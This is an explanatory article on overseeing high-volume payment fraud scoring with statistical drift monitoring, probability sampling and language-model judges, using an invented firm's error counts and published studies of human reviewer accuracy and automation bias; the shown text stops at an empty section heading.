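# Overseeing high-volume fraud scoring with statistical monitoring, sampling and judge models

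## What does it mean to oversee fraud scores without a person checking each one?

A fraud score is a number that a statistical model gives a payment to rate how likely it is to be fraudulent. The model scores each payment while the customer waits, and software uses the score to let the payment through or stop it. Banks, card networks and payment firms all work roughly this way, and no person looks at the great majority of the decisions.

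Overseeing fraud-scoring decisions means finding out whether they are right and acting when they are wrong. The simplest method is per-item review, in which a person examines each decision before or after it takes effect. There are far too many card payments for this. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 329 billion Visa-branded transactions in the fiscal year, an average of 901 million a day. The narrower count of transactions that Visa itself processes reached 72 billion in the quarter to June 2026, up 10% from a year earlier, according to Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

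Vendors and researchers instead propose an arrangement with three parts. Statistics track the decisions as a whole, people review a sample, and a second model, called the judge model, does much of the reviewing or chooses which cases people see.

### How a score becomes a decision

The scoring system receives a set of facts about each payment, such as the amount, the merchant, the time, the device and how the card was used last week. Software turns these into features, the numerical inputs of the model. One card network's system evaluates more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*. The model has learned from past payments which combinations of features tended to go with fraud. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes a set-up in which the model outputs a score between 0 and 1, typically the estimated probability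 of fraud given the features.

A score has no effect until someone attaches consequences to it, mostly by setting thresholds. In the usual scheme, which the payment processor Stripe sets out for merchants in *Fraud scores explained*, payments with low scores pass automatically, those with scores above a set threshold are declined, and those in between go to human reviewers. Stripe's technical documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, gives the example of a payment with a score of 68, which the system rates as "elevated" risk and places in the manual review queue. Other rules can conflict with these thresholds. A firm might accept any payment with a score below 0.5 but also send every payment above a certain amount to a reviewer. Since one payment can trigger both rules, *ARMS* adds an order of priority among them.

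People choose the thresholds at which a fraud score triggers action. Levitt (2025) writes in *When combating cybercrime, humans need AI — and AI needs humans*, an article on Mastercard's own site, that each bank on the company's scoring service can set its own threshold for sending an alert or rejecting a payment. Two banks can therefore treat payments with the same score in opposite ways. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (2026), a technical article that grew out of a conference talk, argues for keeping this policy layer strictly separate from the model, because the right action also depends on how busy the analysts are, the customer's value and legal requirements.

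The review queue contains the hard cases. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail-banking version in which the system first alerts the customer, and a fraud specialist takes over if the customer does not respond. Alerted payments are by definition suspicious but unconfirmed, so a reviewer's error rate in the queue is a poor guide to how the same reviewer would do on ordinary payments.

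A bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent only later, if at all. A cardholder who finds a payment they did not make disputes it, and the bank may reverse it and reclaim the money from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Levitt tells of a tourist in Mexico who used his card at a cash machine. Five minutes later, somebody used the same card details to buy jewellery on the other side of the country. The bank's tools did not flag the purchase, and the bank learned of it only because the man read his statement at home. Such delays are normal. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a real detection system in which the bank had blocked only 1% of the fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Some cardholders never notice, and those frauds stay in the records as legitimate payments. A declined payment cannot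 lead to a chargeback, since no money moved. An honest customer whose payment is declined may complain, or may just use another card.

### One invented firm

Real firms rarely publish their error counts, so the ones used here are for an invented payment firm. It scores 10 million payments a day, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. For simplicity, its software has no middle band and approves or declines every payment immediately. The firm's reviewers look at decisions only after the software has made them.

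| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined | 7,000 | 23,000 | 30,000 |
| Approved | 3,000 | 9,967,000 | 9,970,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Each day, the firm's system approves 3,000 fraudulent payments (missed frauds, or false negatives) and blocks 23,000 legitimate ones (wrongful declines, or false positives).

The base rate is the share of all payments that are fraudulent, here 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that get flagged. If a decline counts as a flag, the scoring system flags 7,000 of 10,000 frauds, so its sensitivity is 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that get flagged, here 23,000 of 9,990,000, or 0.23%.

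That last figure is misleadingly small, because legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1. Declining 0.23% of legitimate payments blocks more than three times as many of them as frauds, so 77% of declines hit an honest customer. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because a system that approved every payment would stop no fraud and still be right about 99.9% of payments, compared with 99.74% for this system.

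The firm can trade one error for the other by moving its threshold. Stripe explains to card issuers that blocking more transactions lets less fraud through but raises the false-positive rate. How many honest customers a firm should turn away to stop one more fraud is a business decision, and the firm can't find the answer in the data through more oversight.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate also apply to the person or judge model that checks the decisions. For this checker, the "bad case" is a wrong decision, either a fraudulent transaction that was approved or a legitimate one that was declined.

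A real firm would not have the full table. It would know only the right-hand column, 30,000 declined and 9,970,000 approved. Much of oversight is estimating the four inner cells from chargebacks, complaints and reviewers' findings.

The firm's fifty reviewers each handle 100 cases a day, for a total of 5,000, or one payment in 2,000. Checking every payment would take 100,000 reviewers, which no firm will hire. Checking only the declines would take 300, six times the present staff, which is expensive but conceivable. So there are too many approvals for people to check, while whether people can check every decline depends on the firm's budget. Whether the law requires a person to check some of those declines is a separate question. Reviewers who read only declines would never see any of the 3,000 missed frauds, because those payments were approved, and they would also make mistakes on the cases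 they did read.

### What each part of the substitute produces

Statistical monitoring tracks rates and distributions over the whole stream, such as the share of payments declined, the spread of the scores or the number of chargebacks per day, and raises an alarm when they look unusual. The invented firm normally declines 0.3% of payments. If it declined 0.45% one morning, the customers, the fraudsters or the model would have changed, or a data feed would have broken. A change over time in the transactions, the scores, or how the two relate to fraud is called drift. An alarm doesn't identify a particular wrong decision, and there may not be one. Levitt gives the example of Mastercard's Safety Net, which monitors the card network for attacks. A surge of activity at one website may come from criminals guessing card numbers or from Cyber Monday shoppers, and Mastercard's staff have to find out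 which.

Reviewers can estimate the error rate across all decisions by checking a sample, provided every decision had a known, non-zero chance of being selected (a probability sample). A reviewer who looks for suspicious payments will find more errors per hour, but the share of errors among those payments does not directly measure the error rate among the rest. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* recommends that analysts audit samples of both automatic approvals and automatic blocks, so that they have a chance of finding each kind of error.

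A judge model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, reviews a decision and the evidence for it and assesses whether the decision was right. How reliable these assessments are has to be tested empirically. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), on validating language models in finance, recommends using judges as structured evaluators rather than as a source of truth, and sending strong disagreements to experts instead of averaging them out.

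A judge model can do two different jobs. A reviewing judge assesses sampled decisions in place of a person. If it errs, the firm's estimated error rate will be wrong, but the firm can discover this by having people re-check some of the same cases. A selecting judge goes through a much larger set of decisions and picks the ones that the fifty reviewers will see. If it passes over a missed fraud, no reviewer sees that case, even if the firm adds more reviewers after the selection step, and the reviewers' own results will look fine.

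Published designs use language models at different stages. The *FAA Framework* (2025) uses one to investigate credit card cases, and its evaluation includes the borderline cases where the detection model is least confident. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), which also covers anti-money-laundering work, uses the judge model outside the live system, to assess candidate versions before release. The designers choose the judge by its agreement with human investigators, and it does not replace them.

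It is hard to tell from public evidence whether a judge model could review all 10 million payments a day. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, and none reported a clean figure for time or money per decision. This may be partly because firms don't publish such figures, since they have good reason not to describe their defences to fraudsters. Gabani acknowledges that the search may also account for some of the gap.

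### Three things oversight can be for

Suppose the fifty reviewers spend a day checking 5,000 randomly chosen approvals. On average, the sample will contain one or two missed frauds. The review will leave nearly all of the day's 3,000 missed frauds uncorrected, but it is at least a start on measuring how often the firm approves fraud. If the reviewers instead check 5,000 randomly chosen declines, about 3,800 will be wrongful, and they can reverse the ones they recognise.

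Oversight can correct individual cases, measure the error rate or detect changes, and an arrangement that does one of these well may fail at another. Correction is measured by coverage, the share of wrong decisions that an arrangement finds soon enough to act on them. Finding one can still be useful after the payment has gone through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* found that more than 90% of accounts had at least one further transaction within a day, so a bank that catches a missed fraud the same evening may still prevent the next one on that card.

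Measuring errors can wait a week and requires reviewing only a representative sample of cases. Noticing a change has to happen quickly and requires a stable baseline, but it doesn't require judging any individual case. It also misses errors that have always been there, so a constant 23,000 wrongful declines a day does not set off an alarm.

Having a person check every score would serve all three purposes at once if the reviewers were accurate. That may be why people who argue about what should replace it so often misunderstand each other.

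### The dispute over what counts as oversight

In *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI*, published in SiliconANGLE in January 2026, Emre Kazim argues that AI systems now make decisions in fraud detection, trading and elsewhere far faster than people can follow one at a time. When such a system fails, as in a market flash crash or a wave of automated account lockouts, he says the damage spreads before anyone notices, and human review at best explains it afterwards. He writes that no serious technology leader believes that a weekly review or a "sampled audit constitutes real oversight" of systems that change so quickly. Because he thinks only AI is fast enough to watch AI, he proposes a monitoring system that is independent of the one it watches and whose actions can be reversed. People would set its rules and thresholds and remain accountable for the results.

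Kazim is co-founder and co-chief executive of Holistic AI, and his advice to technology leaders includes spending money on AI governance tools, so he is an interested party. His premise about speed is sound for a card network, where 901 million transactions a day come to more than 10,000 a second. But his conclusion also requires the overseeing model to be usually right about individual cases, and he offers no figures on that. A second model may also not be independent of the first. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) audited a pipeline for monitoring illicit cryptocurrency transactions and found that the judge model copied the score it was shown.

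In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs raises a different worry about the same mismatch. His example is an insurer whose weekly decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 when it brings in AI, while its review team stays the same size. The share reviewed falls from 10% to perhaps 5%, so the control is weaker even though it is still formally in place. Likewise, if the invented firm doubled its payment volume and kept its fifty reviewers, the share they check would fall from one payment in 2,000 to one in 4,000.

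Arthurs objects to treating a sample as a system for governing decisions, not to sampling itself. He would first settle which decisions a machine may make at all, then increase human review whenever the model changes, complaints come in or reviewers overrule it more often. He writes about insurance, where decisions are slower and usually larger than those on card payments, and he too has something to promote, a framework and a series of books.

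Arthurs asks a firm that cuts back on review to show the evidence that justified the cut. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) reports that Raise, a gift card marketplace, cut the share of orders needing manual review from as much as 18% to 0.25% after it adopted custom models from the fraud vendor Sardine, and that its chargeback rate fell from 0.53% to 0.29%. Because the models changed at the same time as the amount of review, these figures cannot show what the reviewers had been contributing. Chargebacks also reflect only the fraud a system misses, and a system could lower its chargeback rate while declining more honest customers. The falling rate is therefore not evidence that Raise cut review without increasing wrongful declines.

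## How reliable is the human review that is being replaced?

Judging what Raise gave up when it cut manual review requires knowing how often its reviewers were right. Few firms publish such figures, and researchers have seldom measured them. The best public evidence on fraud comes from two experiments in which the same three professional analysts reviewed real payments to one large online retailer. They missed more than half of the fraud in both experiments.

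### What three fraud analysts achieved

The retailer's model scored payments from 0 to 1,000. Software approved those below 500 and declined those above 617, and analysts reviewed most of the rest. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample of payments from this middle band, and half of the sample was fraudulent. The analysts first worked from the payment data alone and then, on new payments, also saw the model's score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with more payments and the band's real fraud rate of 15%. It also let the analysts pass a case to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

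| Experiment | Fraud in sample | Score shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Time per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jesus and colleagues | 50% | No | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| | 50% | Yes | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 15% | No | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 s |
| | 15% | Yes | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 s |

When analysts saw the score, their accuracy fell by 11 points in the first experiment and rose by almost 6 in the second. They always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of the change. The fall in the first experiment was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect mostly honest payments may do worse on a sample that is half fraud.

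Even 82% accuracy is lower than the roughly 85% that would have come from approving every payment in that sample. The retailer cares more about money than accuracy, so Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a wrongful decline as a loss of 0.8 times its value. By this measure the score made no significant difference, because the analysts wrongly declined fewer customers but caught no more fraud. The time saved is also partly a result of how time was counted. The average times appear to include an added 600 seconds for each case passed to a senior colleague. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from the analysts passing on fewer cases.

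If the invented firm's reviewers performed as these analysts did with the score and spent a day on 5,000 randomly chosen declines, they would correctly release about 3,370 of the 3,830 honest customers but wrongly release about 590 of the 1,170 fraudsters. Declined payments differ from middle-band ones, so the real numbers could be better or worse. Still, a firm that treated its reviewers' verdicts as the truth would badly misjudge its own system.

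Reviewers also disagree with each other. Jesus and colleagues gave all three analysts some of the same payments. Without the score, pairs of analysts agreed on 77% of them, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) With the score, kappa was -0.02. The shared set was only about an eighth of each sample, and the researchers think it was too small. Analysts also disagreed in a larger test from cybersecurity. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts reviewed the same unranked queue of 2,000 alerts and escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of them, with kappa near zero.

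Explanations of the score did not help in the second fraud experiment. The analysts saw the six features that had most influenced each score, chosen by one of three common methods. They became slower and no more accurate, and they did about as well when the explanation consisted of random features. They did feel more confident with the genuine explanations, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask reviewers for their opinion. In the anti-money-laundering study *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated reports drafted by a language model. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), bank analysts praised a model's summaries of suspected money mules, people whose accounts are used to move stolen funds. Neither study reports how accurate the investigators or analysts were.

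Three analysts at one retailer are weak evidence for any general claim, but there is little other evidence. Only 3 of the 18 fraud sources in Gabani's survey included evidence from reviewers or users. Researchers who need a figure for reviewer performance assume one. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that an analyst stops 85% of account takeovers but 55% of scams in which the victim was talked into paying. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) leaves reviewer sensitivity for the user to set.

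### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. No one seems to have tested it properly on fraud analysts, but *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a closely similar experiment at Microsoft. Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts to groups and gave each analyst a queue of 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent. For some emails, Bono had switched the verdict and written a plausible justification for the wrong answer.

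When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those who worked without it. When it wrongly labelled a harmless email malicious, the two groups' error rates did not clearly differ (54% and 48%). Analysts seem to have double-checked the agent when it called an email malicious but trusted it when it called one harmless. Its "harmless" verdicts were still usually helpful. On emails that really were harmless, analysts who saw the verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 65% for those who did not.

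Bono concludes that having people check the agent's "harmless" verdicts is of little use. Microsoft sells the agent, and his result supports another remedy equally well, which is to hide the verdict until the analyst has decided and accept more false alarms. This matters for payments because an approval is a "harmless" verdict. Seeing a wrong verdict added most to the errors of Bono's analysts when that verdict was "harmless", and a reviewer auditing approvals for missed fraud is in the same position.

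Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. A fraud reviewer who has to justify every reversal in writing, but not every agreement, has the same incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected.

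Not every study finds that people defer too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public on identifying aircraft, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own job, and suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to try. This objection applies less to Bono's result, because his analysts were professionals whose pay depended partly on accuracy.

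### Rare fraud and long queues

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

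Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. They did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. The shift was not significantly smaller in professionals than in novices. The true effect may be smaller than published, since small studies reported the most extreme results.

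It is unclear how far this carries over to fraud review. Only 0.03% of the invented firm's approvals are fraudulent, so fraud is far rarer there than the targets were in most of these experiments, which should make the problem worse. On the other hand, Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Fraud reviewers may wait weeks to find out, so their shift may be smaller. The experiments also used images, while fraud analysts read records. *You shall not pass*, a study of fake identity documents, is closer to fraud review, and its participants made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when that kind made up 20% of the total. In the two fraud experiments, analysts caught a larger share of fraud when it was rarer, but the researchers had also changed several other things, so the results don't settle the question.

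A firm can test its own reviewers by adding known frauds to their samples and counting how many they catch. This may also reduce reviewers' tendency to miss frauds because they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

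The best field evidence gives little support to fatigue as a weakness of human review, though it looks like the most obvious one. In laboratory studies going back to the 1940s, people watching for rare signals got worse after about half an hour. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, tested this on the real decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1.07 million women, 0.82% of whom had cancer detected at screening. Over 200 consecutive cases without a substantial break, the share of cancers the experts caught did not fall. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. However, an earlier Norwegian study found a small drop in cancers detected, so the question isn't entirely settled.

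These experts chose their own pace and breaks, but fraud reviewers with a growing queue may not be able to. If the invented firm's reviewers each handle a hundred cases in an eight-hour day, they have just under five minutes per case. That is generous compared with the times in the retailer experiments, but *PixSim* assumes a median of six minutes, for which it found no public source. At that speed a hundred cases would take ten hours, so reviewers would have to rush or leave cases unread. Research conflicts on whether time pressure makes people defer more to a machine, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists.

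### One reviewer, three reviewers or a model

The social platform Pinterest has directly compared human and model reviewers, though for content moderation rather than fraud. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that samples content and has language models label it. In an appendix, they score reviewers against labels set by policy experts. The baseline is a single review by a trained professional who is not a policy expert.

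They use F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. A reviewer who flags everything has perfect recall but, when violations are rare, very low precision and so a low F1.

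| Reviewer | F1 against a single human, policy area A | Policy area B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of three humans | +3.4 points | +2.7 points |
| Single models | -8.8 to +0.2 | -4.5 to +2.4 |
| Majority of three model reviews | -1.8 | -0.6 |

A majority vote of three humans beat a single human in both areas, so a single reviewer's verdict is a noisy standard even when the reviewer is trained in the task. Dobi and colleagues write that the best single models scored modestly below the single human, but in their figures Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the single human by 0.2 points in one area and 2.4 in the other. Gemini also beat the three-model majority in both areas, so voting protected Pinterest against a poor choice of model but did not beat the best one.

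Pinterest keeps the absolute scores confidential, so a two-point difference in F1 could separate two excellent reviewers or two mediocre ones. Moderation is also easier for a model than fraud review in one respect, because the content and the written policy usually contain what a reviewer needs, while a payment record may not show whether the cardholder made the payment. The finding about majorities should transfer more easily to fraud, provided the reviewers don't all make the same mistakes. But if the invented firm had three people read every case, its fifty reviewers would get through about 1,670 cases a day instead of 5,000.

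### What people can do besides judge the record

The experiments above mostly test how well people judge the information on their screen, but a fraud analyst can also gather more. At the online retailer, a senior analyst who received a doubtful case would research it further or ask the customer whether they were making the purchase. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that these second reviews always reached the right answer. That is too generous, but a cardholder who denies making the purchase settles a question that the analyst could not settle from the record alone.

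When analysts review only a sample of payments, they can seek information beyond the payment record only for that sample, and by then the money may have gone. A judge model that reads the same record as the scoring model cannot do this at all. A firm can restore some of this ability by having software message the customer, as the retail-banking system described earlier does, or by letting the judge model look up further records. Neither replaces a conversation in which an analyst notices that a customer is repeating what a scammer told them to say.

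People may also recognise a scheme that nobody has described to the model, though none of these experiments measured how often they do. At Pinterest, experts examine violations that recur in the samples and decide whether each is a new threat, an unclear rule or a labelling mistake. But reviewers may rarely see a new scheme in a random sample. If a new scam caused 40 of the invented firm's missed frauds each day, a sample of 5,000 randomly chosen approvals a day would include one of them about once in fifty days. A judge model that selects cases for review could get the scam to reviewers sooner, but only if it already flags such payments as suspicious.

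Finally, a person can answer for a decision. An analyst who declined a payment can tell the customer why, hear new facts and reverse the decision. With sampling, the firm can still name someone responsible for the system, but no one has looked at most of the payments. A judge model can write a reason for each decision, but someone at the firm still has to decide whether to endorse it.

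## What can statistics on the whole stream reveal, and what do they hide?

The invented firm's reviewers leave 9,995,000 payments a day unread. Statistical monitoring covers every payment with very little computation, because the software only has to count. Some statistics use what the firm knows immediately, such as the inputs, the scores and the share of payments declined. Others depend on outcomes that arrive later, mainly chargebacks.

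### Counting before anyone knows which payments were fraudulent

The simplest charts, such as the number of payments per hour and the share declined, are good at catching major failures like a broken data feed.

A firm can also compare the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one. Lenders have long done this, since they may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults. Their usual tool is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard in credit scoring. The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares each band's earlier share of payments, q, with its present share, p:

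PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is zero when no band has changed. By custom, a value below 0.1 means that little has changed and one above 0.25 means a major shift. Suppose the invented firm uses three bands:

| Score band | Earlier share | Present share | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 90% | 88% | 0.0004 |
| Medium risk | 9% | 10% | 0.0011 |
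| High risk | 1% | 2% | 0.0069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0084 |

The high-risk band has doubled, from 100,000 payments a day to 200,000, and the PSI is still less than a tenth of the lowest alarm level. If the other two bands shrank in proportion, the high-risk band would have to grow to more than 6% of payments before the PSI reached 0.1. Fraud is concentrated in a small part of the stream, and the PSI gives little weight to small parts, so a plain count of high-risk payments would be a much better alarm.

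Statistical significance is no better a guide to which differences matter. With 10 million payments a day, chance alone would typically move the high-risk band's share by only about 0.003 percentage points, so a conventional test would flag trivial differences. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that critics find the rules of thumb hard to justify statistically and object to the tests because samples are so large. They suggest measuring how far the two distributions overlap, which is at least easy to interpret. Here the overlap is 98%, which seems as reassuring as the PSI. Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn that two inputs can shift in opposite directions and leave the average score unchanged, so a firm should chart the important inputs as well.

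Small changes that last are easier to see if the firm adds them up. A control chart tracks a number over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − m − k)

Here x is today's figure, m is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a limit h.

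Suppose the firm's daily declines normally vary around 30,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, and something raises the average to 31,000. A single-day alarm set at 33,000 would take about 44 days on average to go off. A CUSUM with k = 500 and h = 5,000 would gain about 500 a day and take about ten days. If the days varied independently, either rule would give a false alarm only once in two or three years. Real payment counts follow weekly and seasonal cycles, so the firm would have to remove those first. If it keeps resetting m to the average of the last few weeks, m will follow a slow change and the chart will never raise an alarm.

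### When the inputs stay the same and their meaning changes

Suppose criminals find a new scheme that gets 500 more fraudulent payments a day past the scoring model. Missed frauds rise by a sixth, from 3,000 to 3,500. But 500 payments are only 0.005% of approvals, and the decline rate barely changes. Even if all 500 landed in the high-risk band without being declined, the PSI would rise by less than a millionth.

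The firm could also monitor smaller parts of the stream. If all 500 payments went to one merchant that normally receives 200 a day, a chart for that merchant would show the jump. But if the firm kept 10,000 such charts, each with a single-day limit three standard deviations above normal, it would get about 13 false alarms a day. Fraudsters can also spread their payments over many merchants.

No number of charts of inputs and scores can reveal a rise in fraud that leaves the mix of inputs unchanged. Researchers distinguish a change in the inputs, often called covariate drift, from a change in the link between inputs and fraud, called concept drift. A holiday sale changes the inputs, because people buy more and at odd hours, but a given kind of purchase may be no more likely to be fraudulent than before. In concept drift, payments that look exactly like last month's honest ones are now more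 often fraudulent. Because the model computes its score from the inputs, the same mix of inputs produces the same mix of scores, and charts of both stay flat however much fraud there is. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites benchmark results in which detectors without labels could not find concept drift unless the inputs had changed as well.

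In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) demonstrated both cases on a public set of 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored its scores, inputs and uncertainty over the next five months. When he added random noise to three inputs, the monitors detected it in every month. When he relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate and left the inputs alone, every reading was the same as with no change. The monitors never used the labels, so this result was inevitable and illustrates the limit rather than testing it.

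His other result is more informative, because the monitors also raised an alarm when the model's performance hadn't suffered. In the first month with added noise, the reading for the inputs fell from 0.95 to 0, the worst possible value, but the model's F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. A firm that retrained its model in response would have done so needlessly.

One way to estimate missed fraud without labels is to add up the model's own fraud probabilities over all approved payments. If 1,000 approved payments each have a 2% chance of being fraudulent, about 20 of them should be. This gives an estimate on the same day, but it works only as long as the probabilities are right, and concept drift makes them wrong. The model in the example gives the new scheme's payments low scores, so the estimate would stay near 3,000 while the true number was 3,500. Solozobov notes that such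 estimates are usually too optimistic under concept drift. He also describes PRODEM, a system by Lebichot and colleagues (2025) that uses a second model to predict when a card-fraud detector is getting worse. PRODEM was developed on Mastercard's private data and works month by month, which is too slow to catch a new scheme in its first week.

### Waiting for chargebacks

The same 500 frauds a day would stand out in the chargebacks, raising a daily count of about 3,000 by a sixth, but the firm has to wait for chargebacks to arrive. In the card system described earlier, the bank took a week to ten days to block a large majority of the compromised cards. Complete records take much longer. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat waits 60 days before treating outcomes as known. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*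 (2018) gives a period of 12 weeks for one of Microsoft's online businesses, and Solozobov says that payment firms often wait 120 days or more. If the invented firm waited 60 days before looking, the new scheme would get 30,000 fraudulent payments through first.

It doesn't have to wait that long. It can check whether more of last week's payments have already led to chargebacks than earlier weeks' payments had at the same age. The Microsoft study uses partial chargeback rates in a similar way, to correct its longer-term estimates. This gives an early warning, but a misleading one if customers start reporting fraud faster or slower than before. For example, if a bank adds a "report fraud" button to its app, quicker reporting might look like a rise in fraud.

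Waiting longer does not reveal frauds that victims never notice. If one victim in ten never reported, the firm would eventually count 2,700 missed frauds a day instead of 3,000. A constant shortfall like this distorts the level of the count but not its trend. A scheme that makes many tiny charges could distort both, because its victims would be less likely than most to notice.

Even complete outcomes can mislead when the amount of fraud changes. Suppose criminals attempt twice as much fraud of the usual kinds, and the model is exactly as good as before. Missed frauds double to 6,000, which makes the model look much worse, but the share of declines that are really fraudulent rises from 23% to 38%, which makes it look much better. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, recommend watching sensitivity and specificity (one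 minus the false-positive rate) instead, because a change in the base rate alone affects neither. In their tests, when only the base rate changed, detectors that tracked the overall error rate raised extra false alarms, but a detector built on these two measures did not.

Firms do get some labels quickly, from the analysts who review alerts. According to Solozobov's summary of 2015 work on card fraud by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a fraud system has to combine these labels carefully with the later ones from customers while fraud patterns change. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system of this kind. It trains one model on the delayed labels and a second, meant to keep up with new kinds of fraud, on recent alerts that investigators have checked. The final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores.

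Analyst feedback is fast, but it covers only payments that the existing model already scored as suspicious, so it would be of little use against a scheme whose payments get low scores. Systems built on it also tend to treat it as more reliable than it is. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) calls it unrealistic to suppose that the person giving feedback is always right. The online retailer's results support this, since its three analysts missed at least half the fraud.

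Because fraud labels arrive late, a firm's data cannot guarantee that the payments it has just approved are safe, however cleverly it uses old labels. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proves this by comparing two cases, one in which all of those payments are legitimate and one in which all are fraudulent. The inputs, scores and labels the firm has so far are consistent with both. To get a guarantee, the firm has to add an assumption about how fast things can change.

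The paper's method requires the firm to state that assumption as a number. The firm takes an upper estimate of the error rate from older, randomly chosen cases, then adds the assumed monthly rate of change multiplied by the average age of the evidence in months. Suppose the invented firm will tolerate fraud in at most 0.05% of its approvals, and its upper estimate from older cases is 0.035%. If it assumes that the rate can worsen by 0.005 percentage points a month, evidence with an average age of two months gives 0.045%, which is within the limit, but evidence older than three months gives a figure above it. If the firm underestimates the monthly change, its true error rate can exceed the limit by the underestimate multiplied by the evidence's average age in months.

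This is a more honest way to run a monitoring system than assuming that last quarter's error rate still holds, but it can require a lot of human review. In simulations on three public datasets, including one of cryptocurrency transactions, the method sent between 24% and 46% of cases to people even when the allowance for change was zero, whereas the invented firm can review 0.05%.

### Declined payments have no outcome

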